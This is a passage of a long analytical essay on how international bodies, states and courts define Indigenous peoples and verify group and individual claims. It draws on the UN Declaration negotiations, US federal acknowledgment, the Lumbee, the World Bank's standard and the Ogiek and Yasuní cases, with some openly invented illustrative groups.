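The wording of the last two factors helps claimants. Neighbours need only recognise a group as distinct, so their evidence can support its claim even if they deny that it is Indigenous. Past subjugation is enough, so a people that wins back its land does not stop being Indigenous. The River Nation, the invented group of city families who bought their land in 1990, could point to its self-identification and perhaps, in time, to a distinct culture, but it was not there first and nobody dispossessed it.

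Daes insisted that the factors could be present to a greater or lesser degree and did not add up to a definition. She gave them no weights and set no minimum number. She blamed the confusion over the term on politics. Some governments wanted to confine it to certain regions, and others wanted to separate "indigenous" from "peoples", which carries a right of self-determination. In her view, no definition could meet those demands and still be precise and coherent. She therefore proposed that a fair-minded body, open to the views of both Indigenous peoples and governments, oversee the declaration and let the concept develop case by case.

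This only partly answers Hatano's question. A rough total does not require a definition that settles every case. The UN publishes estimates of the world's urban population, for example, although countries define "urban" differently. But such a total depends heavily on whether large disputed groups are counted. India's 1991 census recorded about 68 million people in officially designated tribes, enough to change a figure of 300 million by more than a fifth. Hatano was right that the organisations must have had some criterion, and the obvious candidate is Martínez Cobo's definition, which they endorsed.

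A procedure can also decide individual claims without anyone knowing beforehand how many peoples will qualify. Courts handle vague terms such as "reasonable" this way, but it is less help to a government that wants to know what it is agreeing to. The procedure also needs an institution to run it. Article 41 of the 1993 text, the United Nations' *Draft Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples*, called for a UN body "at the highest level", with Indigenous peoples taking part directly. The final Declaration instead calls on UN bodies in general, including the Permanent Forum on Indigenous Issues, to promote it and follow up its effectiveness. None of them has the job of deciding who is Indigenous, so the procedure Daes relied on does not exist.

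### How draft Article 8 disappeared

Article 8 of the draft, which the Working Group agreed in 1993 and its parent body adopted in 1994, gave Indigenous peoples a collective and individual right to maintain their distinct identities, including the right "to identify themselves as indigenous and to be recognized as such". The right to be recognised was more demanding than the right to self-identify, because it implied that somebody, presumably the state, had a duty to recognise them. Only Indigenous peoples held the right, so the article did not require recognition of every claimant, but it gave no way of telling which claimants were Indigenous peoples.

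The United States proposed a different version. Indigenous peoples "may identify themselves" as Indigenous, and the state would recognise them through "a transparent and reasonable process". It would consider a range of factors, and the proposal named seven:

- whether the group identifies itself as Indigenous;
- whether its members descend from people who lived in the area before the state became sovereign there;
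- whether it was once sovereign;
- whether it maintains a distinct community and some form of government;
- whether it has a cultural affinity with a particular area;
- whether it has objective characteristics of its own, such as a language or religion;
- whether the state has historically regarded and treated it as Indigenous.

The last factor would have let a government count its own past refusals against a claimant. Self-identification was only one of the listed factors and had no special weight.

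Luis-Enrique Chávez, the Peruvian diplomat who chaired the governments' negotiations, at first kept the original Article 8 word for word in his proposal, which appeared in the United Nations' *Report of the working group* (2005), dated 1 September. The final negotiating session ran from 5 to 16 December 2005 and from 30 January to 3 February 2006. His revised proposal, published on 22 March 2006 in the United Nations' *Human rights and indigenous issues* (2006), marked Article 8 "Deleted".

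Chávez's account of the session does not explain the deletion or identify who asked for it. The Indigenous Peoples Caucus did not request it, having listed Article 8 as ready for provisional adoption. A Norwegian delegate who ran informal talks on the less contentious articles listed Article 8 neither as settled nor as close to consensus. The United States had proposed the only competing text on record, so its opposition probably helped to block agreement, but it had proposed to rewrite the article, not to remove it.

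When Chávez presented the text to the new Human Rights Council in June 2006, he said that self-identification was the only article the negotiators had not considered, according to the United Nations' *Human Rights Council Discusses Report of Working Group on Declaration* (2006). The simplest explanation is that he had two incompatible versions, had no time left to reconcile them, and badly wanted to finish. Japan complained that his revised text had come out after the last session, so the negotiators never discussed it. Supporters of Article 8 therefore had no chance to defend it there.

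In the Council debate, Nolasco Mamani of the Indian Council of South America pointed out that the original text had recognised a right to identify oneself, but most Indigenous speakers urged governments to adopt the compromise. Mines and Communities carries a statement by Indigenous participants from Asia who had endorsed the draft despite its shortcomings, because it protected their most basic rights and enough states could accept it. Some Asian representatives had called a definition urgent a decade earlier, but by 2006 a declaration without a definition seemed preferable to having no declaration.

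### What Articles 9 and 33 cover instead

The articles on either side of the gap remained in the Declaration. Article 9 protects the right to belong to an Indigenous community or nation, in accordance with that group's traditions and customs. This concerns the person question. The elders rejected Daniel's claim to be Tarrin, and Article 9 gives him no right to overrule them, because his right to belong depends on Tarrin customs.

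Article 33 began as draft Article 32, which let Indigenous peoples determine "their own citizenship". By June 2006, the phrase had become "their own identity or membership" in the text that sponsors put to the Council, the United Nations' *Working group of the Commission on Human Rights* (2006). "Membership" still lets each people decide who belongs to it. "Identity" is broader, and could include a people's decision to call itself Indigenous. Kingsbury finds the principle of group self-identification in the Declaration, and with draft Article 8 gone, the word "identity" is probably the best support for that principle.

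Article 33 is weaker support than Article 8 would have been. It contains no right to recognition, and it gives the right to determine identity only to peoples, whereas Article 8 also gave such a right to individuals. Article 33 also presupposes that the holder of the right is already an Indigenous people. The Tarrin can cite it when a ministry tries to draw up their membership roll for them, but the River Nation would first have to show by some other means that it is an Indigenous people.

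### The African objections and the year's delay

When the Council debated the text, Algeria supported it on behalf of the African Group, the bloc of African states at the UN, and urged others to withdraw their reservations. The Council adopted the Declaration on 29 June 2006 and sent it to the General Assembly. But the African Group then changed its position, and on 9 November it circulated a memorandum arguing that the lack of a definition was legally incorrect and could create tension among ethnic groups and instability between states. Namibia tabled its first changes to the resolution the next day, as the United Nations' *Amendments to draft resolution A/C.3/61/L.18* (2006) shows.

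On 28 November, the General Assembly's human rights committee voted 82 to 67, with 25 abstentions, for Namibia's proposal to allow more time for consultations, according to a United Nations summary of the meeting. Peru's delegate reminded the African states of their support in June. Namibia's delegate replied that 10 of the 14 African members of the Council had abstained, and that Namibia could not adopt a text that contradicted its constitution.

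Several governments objected to the missing definition. Kenya said it could not support the Declaration without one. Jamaica feared that any minority could claim the rights, and ICT News reported the same concern from Namibia and Botswana. Kuwait argued that the Declaration, though not binding, would become part of customary law, so the gap would matter more over time. The Maya land case in Belize showed within a year that this was a fair point.

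Other delegates implied that the term was meaningless in their countries because it covered everybody. Botswana's delegate said that the country was made up of Indigenous people, who could not be against themselves. Myanmar's delegate said that its more than 100 races were all Indigenous and that none had come early or late. These statements make it harder to take the demand for a definition at face value. A definition would help a government that fears the term will let in too many groups, but a government that calls every citizen Indigenous has already decided not to distinguish between groups.

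The full General Assembly confirmed the delay on 20 December 2006, according to the resolution that eventually adopted the Declaration (United Nations, 2007). In the African Union's *Decision on the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples* of January 2007, African heads of state expressed concern about the Declaration's political, economic, social and constitutional implications. They wanted to negotiate changes on five subjects: the definition of Indigenous peoples, self-determination, land and resources, separate political and economic institutions, and national and territorial integrity.

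The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights (2007) disagreed with them. In an advisory opinion adopted in Accra in May, it held that a definition was neither necessary nor useful, because no single definition could capture the characteristics of Indigenous populations. It preferred to identify these populations by three main characteristics: self-identification; a special attachment to traditional land that is fundamental to their survival as peoples; and subjugation, marginalisation, dispossession, exclusion or discrimination because their culture or way of life differs from the dominant model.

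The Commission's list leaves out Daes's first factor, prior occupation of a territory. It explained that in Africa "indigenous" does not mean "first inhabitants" as opposed to people from elsewhere, and that all Africans can legitimately consider themselves native to the continent. The Commission thus accepted Botswana's point about the word's ordinary meaning but denied that it settles the legal question. It looks instead at whether the dominant society has pushed a group aside for living differently. The Commission added that the concept is meant to secure equal rights for historically marginalised groups, not to place some citizens above others.

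The Commission's wording is stricter than Daes's in one respect, because it refers to "a state of" subjugation or exclusion and does not say that past mistreatment is enough. Under a literal reading, a herding people that recovered its pastures and gained a fair share of power might no longer qualify. The Commission probably did not intend this, since it presented the characteristics as examples and not as a complete list.

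The African Group also feared that tribal communities might take the right to belong to a nation, in Article 9, as permission to choose to belong to one country while living in another. The Commission replied that many African communities already identify with relatives across a border, and that this had never prevented states from deciding who their citizens were.

The dispute continued after the opinion. Cultural Survival's *Declaration Held Hostage by African States* reports that the African Group produced a revised declaration the same month, with changes to more than 30 provisions. The final compromise was much smaller. Negotiators added the protection for the territorial integrity of states in Article 46 and a line in the preamble acknowledging that the situation of Indigenous peoples varies between regions and countries, but they did not add a definition.

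On 13 September 2007 the Assembly adopted the Declaration by 143 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Declaration on Rights of Indigenous Peoples*. Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States voted against. None of the four doubted that it had Indigenous peoples, and in the Council they had complained about self-determination, land and the negotiating process, not the missing definition. The United Nations Permanent Forum on Indigenous Issues' *Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples* lists Bangladesh, Kenya and Nigeria, which had all asked for a definition, among the abstentions. Namibia and Botswana, however, neither opposed the text nor abstained. Most African governments seem to have worried more about secession than about the definition, because their resistance ended once the text protected existing borders.

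### Should the term stay open?

Outsiders have long defined Indigenous peoples, usually for their own purposes. At the Berlin conference of 1884–85, the colonial powers promised to protect the "indigenous populations" of Africa, meaning the people they were about to rule. The League of Nations applied the term to peoples it considered not yet able to stand by themselves. In 1938 the American states used it for the descendants of the first inhabitants, whom they intended to integrate completely into national life. Later, some countries decided who was Indigenous by parentage or a fraction of "blood". Daes called this discriminatory because it denied Indigenous people the right to determine their own membership.

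These objections are to definitions that outsiders impose, so they would not rule out one that Indigenous peoples had helped to write. Leaving the term undefined also does not stop a government from imposing its own definition at home, as Myanmar's statement shows. But in 2006 states had the votes to decide what any definition would say, and the American list and the proposals to confine the term to the Americas and Oceania suggest what they might have agreed on. Indigenous representatives therefore had good reason to prefer no definition.

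A more principled argument is that a people's right to determine its own future must include the right to say what it is. Daes described a group's choice to remain distinct as an exercise of self-determination. But only peoples have this right, so a group cannot use it to prove that it is a people. A group is free to describe itself as it likes, but when its description obliges others to return land or halt a mine, they have a legitimate interest in whether it is true. Self-determination is therefore a good reason to give a group's own account great weight and to let established peoples control their membership, but it does not rule out outside scrutiny of a new claim.

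The variety of Indigenous peoples, which supporters of an open term also cite, rules out only narrow definitions. A test based on conquest by European settlers would work in Canada but not in Cameroon, whereas the wording of Convention 169 works on several continents. Daes's criticism that the Convention had merely merged "indigenous" and "tribal" into one broad test of distinctiveness concerns precision, and a broad test can still exclude the River Nation. Her own idea of peoples native to a particular ancestral territory would also work in any region. That idea was unacceptable mainly because it would have covered groups that some governments wanted to leave out.

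Kingsbury defends openness because he sees the concept as still developing. In the constructivist approach he proposed in 1998, in response to the controversy in Asia, the meaning of "indigenous peoples" develops through use rather than being fixed in advance. Groups make claims in particular places, international institutions draw general ideas from many such claims, and courts and officials adapt those ideas to the next case. He still requires a group to identify itself as a distinct ethnic group and wish to keep that identity, to have a long connection with its region, and to have suffered, or be vulnerable to, severe disruption, dislocation or exploitation. He treats other features, such as descent from earlier occupants, as strong evidence but not as requirements.

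Leaving the term open allows the law to develop through cases that its drafters never imagined, which is how a term from the colonial Americas came to protect African herders. It also creates uncertainty, which mostly harms the weaker party. A claimant can argue from earlier decisions if independent courts apply the concept, but has little basis for a challenge if the only judge is the ministry that denies that the country has any Indigenous peoples. The Asian representatives who wanted a definition in 1995 were in that position, and neither Kingsbury's approach nor Daes's procedure helps them much without a judge outside the government.

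### The American Declaration of 2016

The Organization of American States adopted its own declaration on Indigenous rights in June 2016. Like the UN text, it is not a treaty and does not define Indigenous peoples. But Article I makes self-identification "a fundamental criterion" for deciding whom the declaration covers. It also requires states to respect the right to identify as Indigenous, individually or collectively, in keeping with each Indigenous people's practices and institutions.

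The first part repeats Convention 169's formula but omits the convention's objective criteria. The word "a" again implies other criteria, but the article does not name them. A court would have to find them elsewhere, for example in the convention or in its own earlier decisions. The second part protects individual self-identification, as draft Article 8 of the UN text had done, but ties it to each people's own practices, so Daniel could not use it to compel the Tarrin to add him to their roll.

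The drafters in the Americas started with a definition. Daes reported that their 1995 draft described Indigenous peoples as descendants of the earliest inhabitants and offered cultural distinctiveness as an alternative test. Over the next two decades they replaced the definition with self-identification, whereas the UN negotiators rejected a definition and lost the self-identification clause too. Agreement was easier in a single region. Latin American governments had told the UN in the 1990s that they understood well enough what "indigenous" meant in their own countries, and many had already accepted the same formula by ratifying Convention 169.

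## How states and courts check a group's claim

No UN body decides which groups are Indigenous peoples, so the decision falls to institutions that can grant or withhold something, such as a government funding health care, a bank financing a road or a court hearing a land case. These institutions require very different amounts of proof.

### Barume's procedure

Special Rapporteur Barume's 2025 report, the UN's most recent advice, calls on every state to identify the particular peoples within its borders, so that it can deliver services to them and protect their identity from "pretenders or fraudsters". The state should start from a group's self-identification and combine it with objective criteria, by which he mainly means the historical injustices the group has suffered. It can also consider descent and surviving institutions, as in Article 1 of Convention 169. It may ask a group for more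 information, but its decision must be open to challenge in court, and the process must include peoples who have lost their land or language. By pretenders he means groups that claim the status without having suffered "the same or similar" injustices, and he leaves it to state institutions and Indigenous organisations to deal with them jointly.

This test still relies on outside judgment, since an official or a judge can reject a group that sincerely considers itself Indigenous if they find nothing in its past to remedy. Unlike the 1957 treaty's test, though, it depends on what others did to a people, which doesn't change when their grandchildren take jobs in the city. The Tarrin would pass because they lost most of their valley to a colonial government, but the River Nation would not.

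The difficulty is that Barume gives no measure of "similar". *Interactive Dialogue with the Special Rapporteur on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples* (2025), a summary by the Geneva human rights centre GCHRAGD, reports that Indonesia's delegate raised this when the Human Rights Council discussed the report in September 2025. The delegate argued that the label loses its meaning if any community that has suffered human rights violations can claim it. Barume's test is narrower than that, since he requires racial discrimination that cost a people its ancestral land and threatened its culture. But Indonesia also argued that all its citizens suffer the consequences of colonisation, which would leave nobody to single out. A state that recognises a people under this test also comes close to admitting liability.

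Most of the 27 states that spoke welcomed the report, and Canada backed a legal route to recognition based on self-identification. Sudan asked whether recognition would create a hierarchy among citizens. Of the Indigenous speakers, the Crimean Tatar Youth Center came closest to rejecting an outside test. It said that recognition must rest on self-identification and that a state's view cannot determine whether a people exists. The Winnemem Wintu, a Californian people without federal recognition, warned that recognition systems often impose conditions that damage traditional leadership. GCHRAGD records no objection from any of the ten Indigenous delegations to the passage on pretenders. Indigenous Peoples Rights International (2025), an advocacy organisation, welcomed Barume's warning against extending the rights to other groups indiscriminately.

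The official follow-up was mild. A Council draft resolution encouraged states to consider his recommendations, and the Council renewed his mandate for three years (UN Human Rights Council, 2026). The UN Permanent Forum on Indigenous Issues' *Draft report* (2025), written a few months before the Council met, criticized some countries because they "stopped short" of meaningful discussion of self-identification.

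In his April 2026 *Statement by the UN Special Rapporteur on the rights of Indigenous Peoples*, Barume described the procedure as three cumulative steps. A state acknowledges the injustices, writes the peoples' rights into its law, and then registers the peoples so that nobody confuses them with other groups. His examples of other groups include "tribal peoples". This is odd, because Convention 169 protects tribal peoples too, and his 2025 report cites an earlier Special Rapporteur who counted many Asian "tribal peoples" as Indigenous. A registrar who took the 2026 wording literally could exclude those Asian peoples.

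### Federal acknowledgment in the United States

American officials ask for much more. Since 1978 a group has been able to petition the Department of the Interior for acknowledgment as an Indian tribe, which brings powers of self-government and access to federal health care, housing and education programmes. The rules are in the eCFR's *Procedures for Federal Acknowledgment of Indian Tribes* (2015), part of the online edition of federal regulations. A petitioner has to meet seven criteria:

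- Somebody has identified it as an American Indian entity, more or less continuously, since 1900.
- It is a distinct community and has been one since 1900.
- It has kept political influence or authority over its members since 1900.
- It provides its governing document, or a written account of how it governs itself and whom it admits.
- Its members descend from a historical Indian tribe, or from several that combined.
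- Most of its members do not belong to a tribe that already has recognition.
- Congress has not ended or forbidden a federal relationship with it.

Groups that can prove the government once acknowledged them can use an alternative to the second and third criteria. The rules also exclude recently formed organisations, so the River Nation would fail before anyone looked at its evidence.

Self-identification has a small role. It is the last of seven kinds of evidence listed for the first criterion, after sources such as federal records, newspapers and scholarly work, and the department added it only in 2015. A group's statement today is weak evidence by itself, because the group must also show that someone identified it as Indian in earlier years such as 1910 and 1950.

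Petitioners can use marriage patterns, shared work, ceremonies, or discrimination by their neighbours as evidence that they are a community. If at least half the members at a given time had married other members, that proves both community and political authority for that time. Quarrels within the group over its property or policies also count as evidence of political authority. The placement of the group's children in Indian boarding schools counts as evidence of community, although the government used those schools to assimilate them.

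Proving descent takes the most paperwork. According to the Department of the Interior's *Supporting Statement A* (2024), staff genealogists use members' ancestry charts to trace each line back to a historical tribe, while anthropologists and historians examine the other criteria. The staff then issue a proposed finding. If it is negative, the group can ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge. The Assistant Secretary for Indian Affairs makes the final decision.

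The standard of proof looks lenient, since the department requires only a "reasonable likelihood" that the facts are true and must allow for periods when evidence is scarce. Yet from 1980 to March 2026 it accepted 18 petitions and refused 34, little more than one decision a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Recognition of Tribes* (2026). The Pamunkey of Virginia were the last to succeed, in 2015. The Shinnecock of Long Island, among the first to petition, applied in 1978 and waited until 2010 for recognition. Between 2001 and 2005 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, produced four reports on the process. Their titles, as listed by the Bureau of Indian Affairs, mention delay, a backlog and decisions with an unclear basis.

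Some petitioners may not have been tribes, so a low acceptance rate doesn't prove that real tribes were refused. The grounds for refusal are slightly better evidence. Sixteen of the 34 refused groups failed four or five criteria, but six failed only one. Because all seven criteria are compulsory, a group with strong evidence on six can still be refused. The Bureau of Indian Affairs' *Petitions Resolved* lists the Little Shell Chippewa of Montana as "Denied", but Congress recognised them in the defence act for the 2020 fiscal year, so at least one of the two decisions was wrong.

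Until 2025, a group that had been refused US federal recognition could not petition again. Two federal courts found the Interior Department's reasons for this ban arbitrary, and since March 2025 a refused group may ask to petition again if changed rules or new evidence could plausibly reverse the result. By March 2026, three groups had asked: the Miami Nation of Indiana, the Burt Lake Band of Michigan and the Schaghticoke of Connecticut.

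### The Lumbee and the route through Congress

Congress can recognise a tribe without applying any of the seven criteria. The Lumbee of North Carolina first asked Congress for recognition in 1888, according to OPB's *North Carolina’s Lumbee Tribe receives full federal recognition after 137-year effort* (2025). In 1956 Congress acknowledged them by name but denied them the services that Indians receive because of their status. The Interior Department's lawyers long read that act as also barring the Lumbee from petitioning the department for recognition, and reversed their opinion only in 2016.

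The Lumbee still preferred to seek recognition through Congress. Descent would probably have been the hardest criterion for them to meet, because their ancestors seem to have come from several peoples and the state of North Carolina has known them by a series of names since 1885. They also have about 50,000 members, according to Native News Online's *Lumbee Tribe Set for Federal Recognition Under NDAA Passed by Senate*, so the genealogy alone would have been a huge task.

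The Lumbee gained federal recognition through the annual defence act, which President Trump signed on 18 December 2025. Ten days earlier Michell Hicks, principal chief of the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, had objected that the Lumbee had met none of the standards other tribes had to meet. In a statement carried by Buffalo's Fire, a Native news outlet, he said that their "repeated refusal to undergo federal verification" threatened the credibility of the whole process. That criticism is unfair for the decades before 2016, when the Interior Department would not have accepted a petition, but reasonable for the years since. The Eastern Band also runs casinos in the same state and had a commercial reason to oppose a new tribe, so its objection needs as much scrutiny as the Lumbee claim.

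Politicians had their own interests in supporting the Lumbee. Buffalo's Fire notes that both Trump and Kamala Harris did so during the 2024 presidential campaign, when North Carolina was closely fought. These interests do not make the Lumbee claim false, and the Lumbee had a long public history as an Indian community. But the vote is poor evidence either way, because recognition was attached to a defence bill and legislators did not have to decide whether the facts were right. A people with an equally good case but few voters would find this route much harder. Members of Congress introduced 134 recognition bills between 1975 and 2013, of which 24 became law. By March 2026, seven more groups had bills pending.

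The Department of the Interior's *Lumbee Tribe Added to Official List of Federally Recognized Tribes* (2026) confirmed the change on 30 January, bringing the number of recognised tribes to 575. Members can receive federal benefits only after a check of the membership roll. Jones (2026), reporting from Robeson County in *The Newest Federally Recognized Tribe Wants Better Healthcare*, writes that the tribe's chairman called access to the Indian Health Service the biggest benefit. Heart disease and diabetes are common in the county. In 2022 congressional budget analysts estimated that Lumbee health benefits would cost nearly $250 million over four years.

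A group that has not been recognized by Congress or the Interior Department is unlikely to win recognition in court. American judges treat recognition as a political question, and in 2019 a federal appeals court declined to order a group added to the list of recognized tribes because the group had not first petitioned the department.

### The World Bank's screening

The World Bank has to make the same kind of judgment before it lends money for a project, but it has months, not decades. Its current rules, Environmental and Social Standard 7, took effect in 2018. They cover a distinct social and cultural group that has four characteristics "in varying degrees":

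- It identifies itself as an Indigenous social and cultural group, and others recognise this identity.
- It is collectively attached to a distinct habitat, ancestral territory or area of seasonal use, and to the natural resources there.
- It has customary institutions distinct from those of mainstream society.
- It has a distinct language or dialect, often different from the official one.

The Bank itself screens the project area. It can bring in specialists, and it consults the groups concerned and the borrowing government. It doesn't ask for ancestry charts or proof of who arrived first. A group that lost its land within its members' lifetimes, through eviction, conflict or urban growth, can still qualify.

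The phrase "in varying degrees" makes the Bank's test much easier to meet than the American one, because strength on one point can make up for weakness on another. It also leaves a lot of discretion to staff, who work for an institution that wants the loan to go ahead. A lenient test makes sense because the finding applies only to the project. If the Bank wrongly includes a village, the borrower does some unnecessary consultation and perhaps redesigns a road, whereas a herding people wrongly left out may lose their pasture to a reservoir.

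### The Ogiek in the African Court

Courts usually check a group's claim after a government has acted on its own view of it. In October 2009 Kenya's forest service gave the Ogiek, a hunter-gatherer people of the Mau Forest, thirty days to leave. The African Commission took their case to the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights, which ruled on 26 May 2017. Kenya argued that the Ogiek were a mixture of ethnic communities and not a distinct group. At the hearing its lawyers conceded that they were an Indigenous population, but said that today's Ogiek had modernised and lived like other Kenyans.

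The African Charter doesn't define Indigenous peoples, so the Court drew on the African Commission's criteria and on a list that matches Daes's four factors. It then applied them in turn.

On priority in time, the Court found from the parties' submissions and various reports that the Ogiek had occupied and used the forest in Kenya before others, and had depended on it for centuries as a home and a source of food and livelihood. The Court gave more attention to this attachment to the land than to any exact date of arrival.

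On cultural distinctiveness, the judges accepted that the Ogiek consist of separate clans and that very few people still speak their language, but they gave more weight to the social norms and ways of getting food that set the Ogiek apart from neighbouring peoples. Kenya's argument about modern life was most relevant here, but it failed because a people can change a good deal without merging into the majority.

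The Ogiek identified themselves as a distinct people, and the Maasai, Kipsigis and Nandi who lived around them recognised them as one. Neighbours who compete for the same land have little reason to falsely describe a group as a separate people, so their recognition was stronger evidence than support from sympathetic campaigners.

The last factor was subjugation. The Court pointed to evictions, forced assimilation and the lack of official recognition. Kenya therefore could not use its refusal to recognise the Ogiek as evidence against them, because that refusal was part of the mistreatment supporting their claim.

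The judges concluded that the Ogiek were an Indigenous population entitled to special protection. Kenya had also argued that it needed to remove the Ogiek to conserve the forest, but the Court found that other settlers and the government's own logging and settlement decisions had done most of the damage. In 2022 it ordered Kenya to pay compensation, return the land under collective title and fully recognise the Ogiek. Kenya has not complied, so the Ogiek still lack the land despite an unusually thorough finding that they are Indigenous.

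### Peru's rondas campesinas

The Ogiek met all the factors fairly clearly, but the *rondas campesinas*, or peasant patrols, of northern Peru are a harder case. Farmers in the province of Chota organised the first one in 1976 to catch cattle thieves. The patrols spread, and their assemblies began to settle disputes over land, debts and family matters, because the police and courts were distant or corrupt. Most members speak Spanish, and many call themselves peasants, though the rondas' national federation has also claimed an Indigenous identity.

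A 2003 Peruvian statute extends to the rondas the rights of Indigenous peoples and of peasant and native communities, where those rights fit their situation and favour them, but it doesn't declare the rondas to be Indigenous peoples. Peru told the Human Rights Council in 2025 that it had officially identified 55 Indigenous peoples, only four of them in the Andes.

The members could argue under Convention 169 that they descend from the people who lived in the region at the time of the Spanish conquest. But the treaty requires a people to "retain" some of its own institutions, and the patrols, or rondas, date from 1976. The members might answer that the patrols are a new form of an older practice of communal justice, but they would need evidence of this from each area. Barume's test helps them more because it does not count the loss of land or language against a people, and Andean peasants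 lost both to colonial rule and the big estates. Their self-identification is mixed, perhaps because for decades "Indian" was an insult and the state preferred "peasant".

Part of the trouble is that a ronda is an institution, like a council of elders, and not a people. It makes more sense to ask whether the communities that run a patrol are Indigenous, and to treat the patrol as evidence that they govern themselves. Some communities would probably qualify and others would not. Laws that extend particular powers to the rondas do so without settling which ones. That is probably adequate for a dispute over who may arrest a cattle thief, but not for deciding who can refuse consent to a mine.

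### Missing records and interested judges

All these tests rely on evidence that colonial governments often destroyed or never created. Virginia's Racial Integrity Act of 1924 limited racial categories in official records to "white" and "colored." Virginia's tribes later had to prove that others had continuously identified them as Indian, even though the state's own files listed them as non-Indian. The Pamunkey met this requirement, but six other Virginia tribes won recognition from Congress in 2018 instead. In California, the United States negotiated treaties but never ratified them, leaving many groups without the ratified treaties and reservations that serve as proof elsewhere.

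Some groups cannot apply for recognition. In the 1950s and 1960s, Congress ended the recognition of about 109 tribes to merge their members into the general population, and only Congress can restore it. These tribes do not lack records, since the government knew who they were when it ended their recognition.

Officials can allow for missing evidence, as the American rules require, but a generous allowance also helps claimants who have no records because their group never existed. Officials can limit this risk by asking why the records are missing. For example, Virginia's 1924 statute is a good, easily checked explanation for gaps in that state's records, but it doesn't explain gaps in Ohio's. Evidence from neighbours, as in the Ogiek case, also helps because it is harder to destroy than a file.

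Bias is difficult to correct for when the government that verifies a claim may have to return land, pay for services or give up a mining licence if it accepts the claim. Governments can also set conditions that have little to do with being Indigenous. Russia reserves its special status for Indigenous peoples with fewer than 50,000 members, so a people could lose protection if its population grew past that limit. In Argentina, the legislature of Mendoza province voted in 2024 to declare that the province had no Mapuche communities, but the Centro de Estudios Legales y Sociales, an Argentine human rights group, told the Council that it has dozens.

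Tanzania rejects the whole category of Indigenous peoples. Its delegate told the Council in 2025 that the country has no specific Indigenous people and that any Tanzanian of African descent is Indigenous by law. Barume attributes such positions to limited awareness of the African Commission's work. That explanation is too generous, because the Commission had answered this argument 18 years earlier and Barume had just explained to the same meeting how the legal term differs from the dictionary word.

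In 2006 Botswana's delegate said that the entire country was made up of Indigenous people. In 2025 Botswana agreed that states must recognise Indigenous peoples as holders of specific rights, and reported that it had set up a committee of ministries to work on those rights. The term still meant the same thing, but Botswana had a new government, whose president, Duma Boko, had once worked as a lawyer for Indigenous peoples. At least in Botswana, the earlier refusal to recognise distinct Indigenous peoples was a political choice that a clearer definition would not have changed.

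### The dispute over "local communities"

A government that dislikes the term "Indigenous Peoples" can also dilute it. Environmental bodies increasingly write "Indigenous Peoples and local communities", or IPLC, as though the two had the same rights. The pairing began with the environmental treaties of the 1992 Rio summit. Under the Convention on Biological Diversity, for example, states must respect the knowledge of "indigenous and local communities", but only "subject to" national legislation. Barume points out that neither the UN Declaration nor Convention 169 mentions local communities in this way, and that few states have defined them.

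The weaker set of rights could become the standard for both groups. States would then only have to consult local residents instead of seeking a people's consent, and they could treat ancestral territory as "community land" that a ministry can reassign. Barume suspects that some states want this, since they promote the combined term abroad while denying at home that they have any Indigenous peoples. He asks the UN to keep the two groups separate, with their own forums like those under the convention on desertification. Where a text has to mention both, he wants a footnote explaining that their rights differ.

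Vaguer wording can be useful. In Africa, the World Bank's standard offers "Sub-Saharan African Historically Underserved Traditional Local Communities" as an alternative to "Indigenous Peoples", so that a government that rejects the second term can accept the same safeguards for the same people. This works because a group must still meet the Bank's four characteristics, so the new label does not cover every village near a project. The term "Indigenous Peoples and local communities" (IPLC) has no such test. Changing the name does little harm if the criteria and rights stay the same, although even the Bank's label does not help a people claim self-determination.

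Under strict separation, a farming village that has used a forest for two centuries may have a strong moral claim to it but no treaty to cite. Barume would let national law develop land rights for such communities, which seems right and would also give them less reason to call themselves Indigenous. Egypt supported clear boundaries for a different reason, to stop anyone from exploiting the concepts against national unity. A government can use clear boundaries to exclude people as easily as it can use vague ones to weaken their rights.

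### Peoples in isolation

Some peoples will never file a claim because they avoid all contact with outsiders, as the Tagaeri and Taromenane do in and around Yasuní National Park in the Ecuadorian Amazon. Asking them whether they are Indigenous would expose them to common diseases, to which they have little immunity, and protection is meant to prevent that harm. In 2026 Barume listed the exposure of isolated peoples among the main trends in the complaints he receives.

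Article 44 of the American Convention on Human Rights allows any person or organisation to petition the Inter-American Commission about a violation of somebody else's rights, so victims don't have to complain themselves. A group of Ecuadorians petitioned on behalf of the Tagaeri and Taromenane in 2006. In May of that year, the Commission asked Ecuador for interim measures to protect them, long before any court had ruled on the facts.

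In its September 2024 judgment, the Inter-American Court treated the decision to stay isolated as an exercise of self-determination, so it could rely on the two peoples' conduct instead of the statement that other claimants make. They had moved away from roads and driven off intruders with spears, which made it clear enough that they wanted to live apart. The Court found that Ecuador had violated their rights, including their collective right to their territory, and ordered the state to respect a 2023 referendum in which Ecuadorians had voted against extracting the oil under part of the park.

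The judges also applied the precautionary principle. Nobody knows exactly where isolated groups move, and the evidence is usually indirect, such as footprints, abandoned shelters, houses seen from the air and reports from neighbouring communities. The Court held that Ecuador must act to prevent serious or irreversible harm even without full certainty about what oil projects would do to the two peoples. A gap in the evidence therefore counts against the driller, whereas under the American rules it usually hurts the claimant.

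Recognizing an uncontacted group from traces is easier to defend than doing so for a group that could speak for itself. If the traces are misread, some oil is left undrilled, whereas wrongly dismissing them could kill a whole people. The group itself is also not competing for benefits, though others may use it for their own ends. In 2007 Peru's president, Alan García, wrote that opponents of oil drilling had invented the figure of the uncontacted forest native. Campaigners have a motive to find traces of people in an oil field, and a ministry that sells drilling rights has a motive to miss them, so the search should not be left to either alone.

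## How a person's claim to belong is checked

Hunting rights, reserved jobs and votes in Indigenous elections go to individuals, so someone has to check each person's claim as well as the group's. Many courts and agencies use a three-part test that requires descent from the people, self-identification as a member, and acceptance by the group. Martínez Cobo's paragraph 381 includes only the last two conditions.

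### Descent, self-identification and acceptance

Australia's federal government adopted the three-part test around 1980. A person must be of Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander descent, identify as such, and be accepted by the community where he or she lives. Justice Brennan put the last part differently in *Mabo v Queensland (No 2)*, the 1992 High Court judgment that recognised native title. He wrote that membership of an Indigenous people depends on biological descent and on mutual recognition between the person and the elders, or others with traditional authority. Suppose a woman's grandmother left her people's country for Sydney. An Aboriginal organisation there may know the woman well, while the elders of her grandmother's people have never heard of her. She would pass the government's test but might fail Brennan's.

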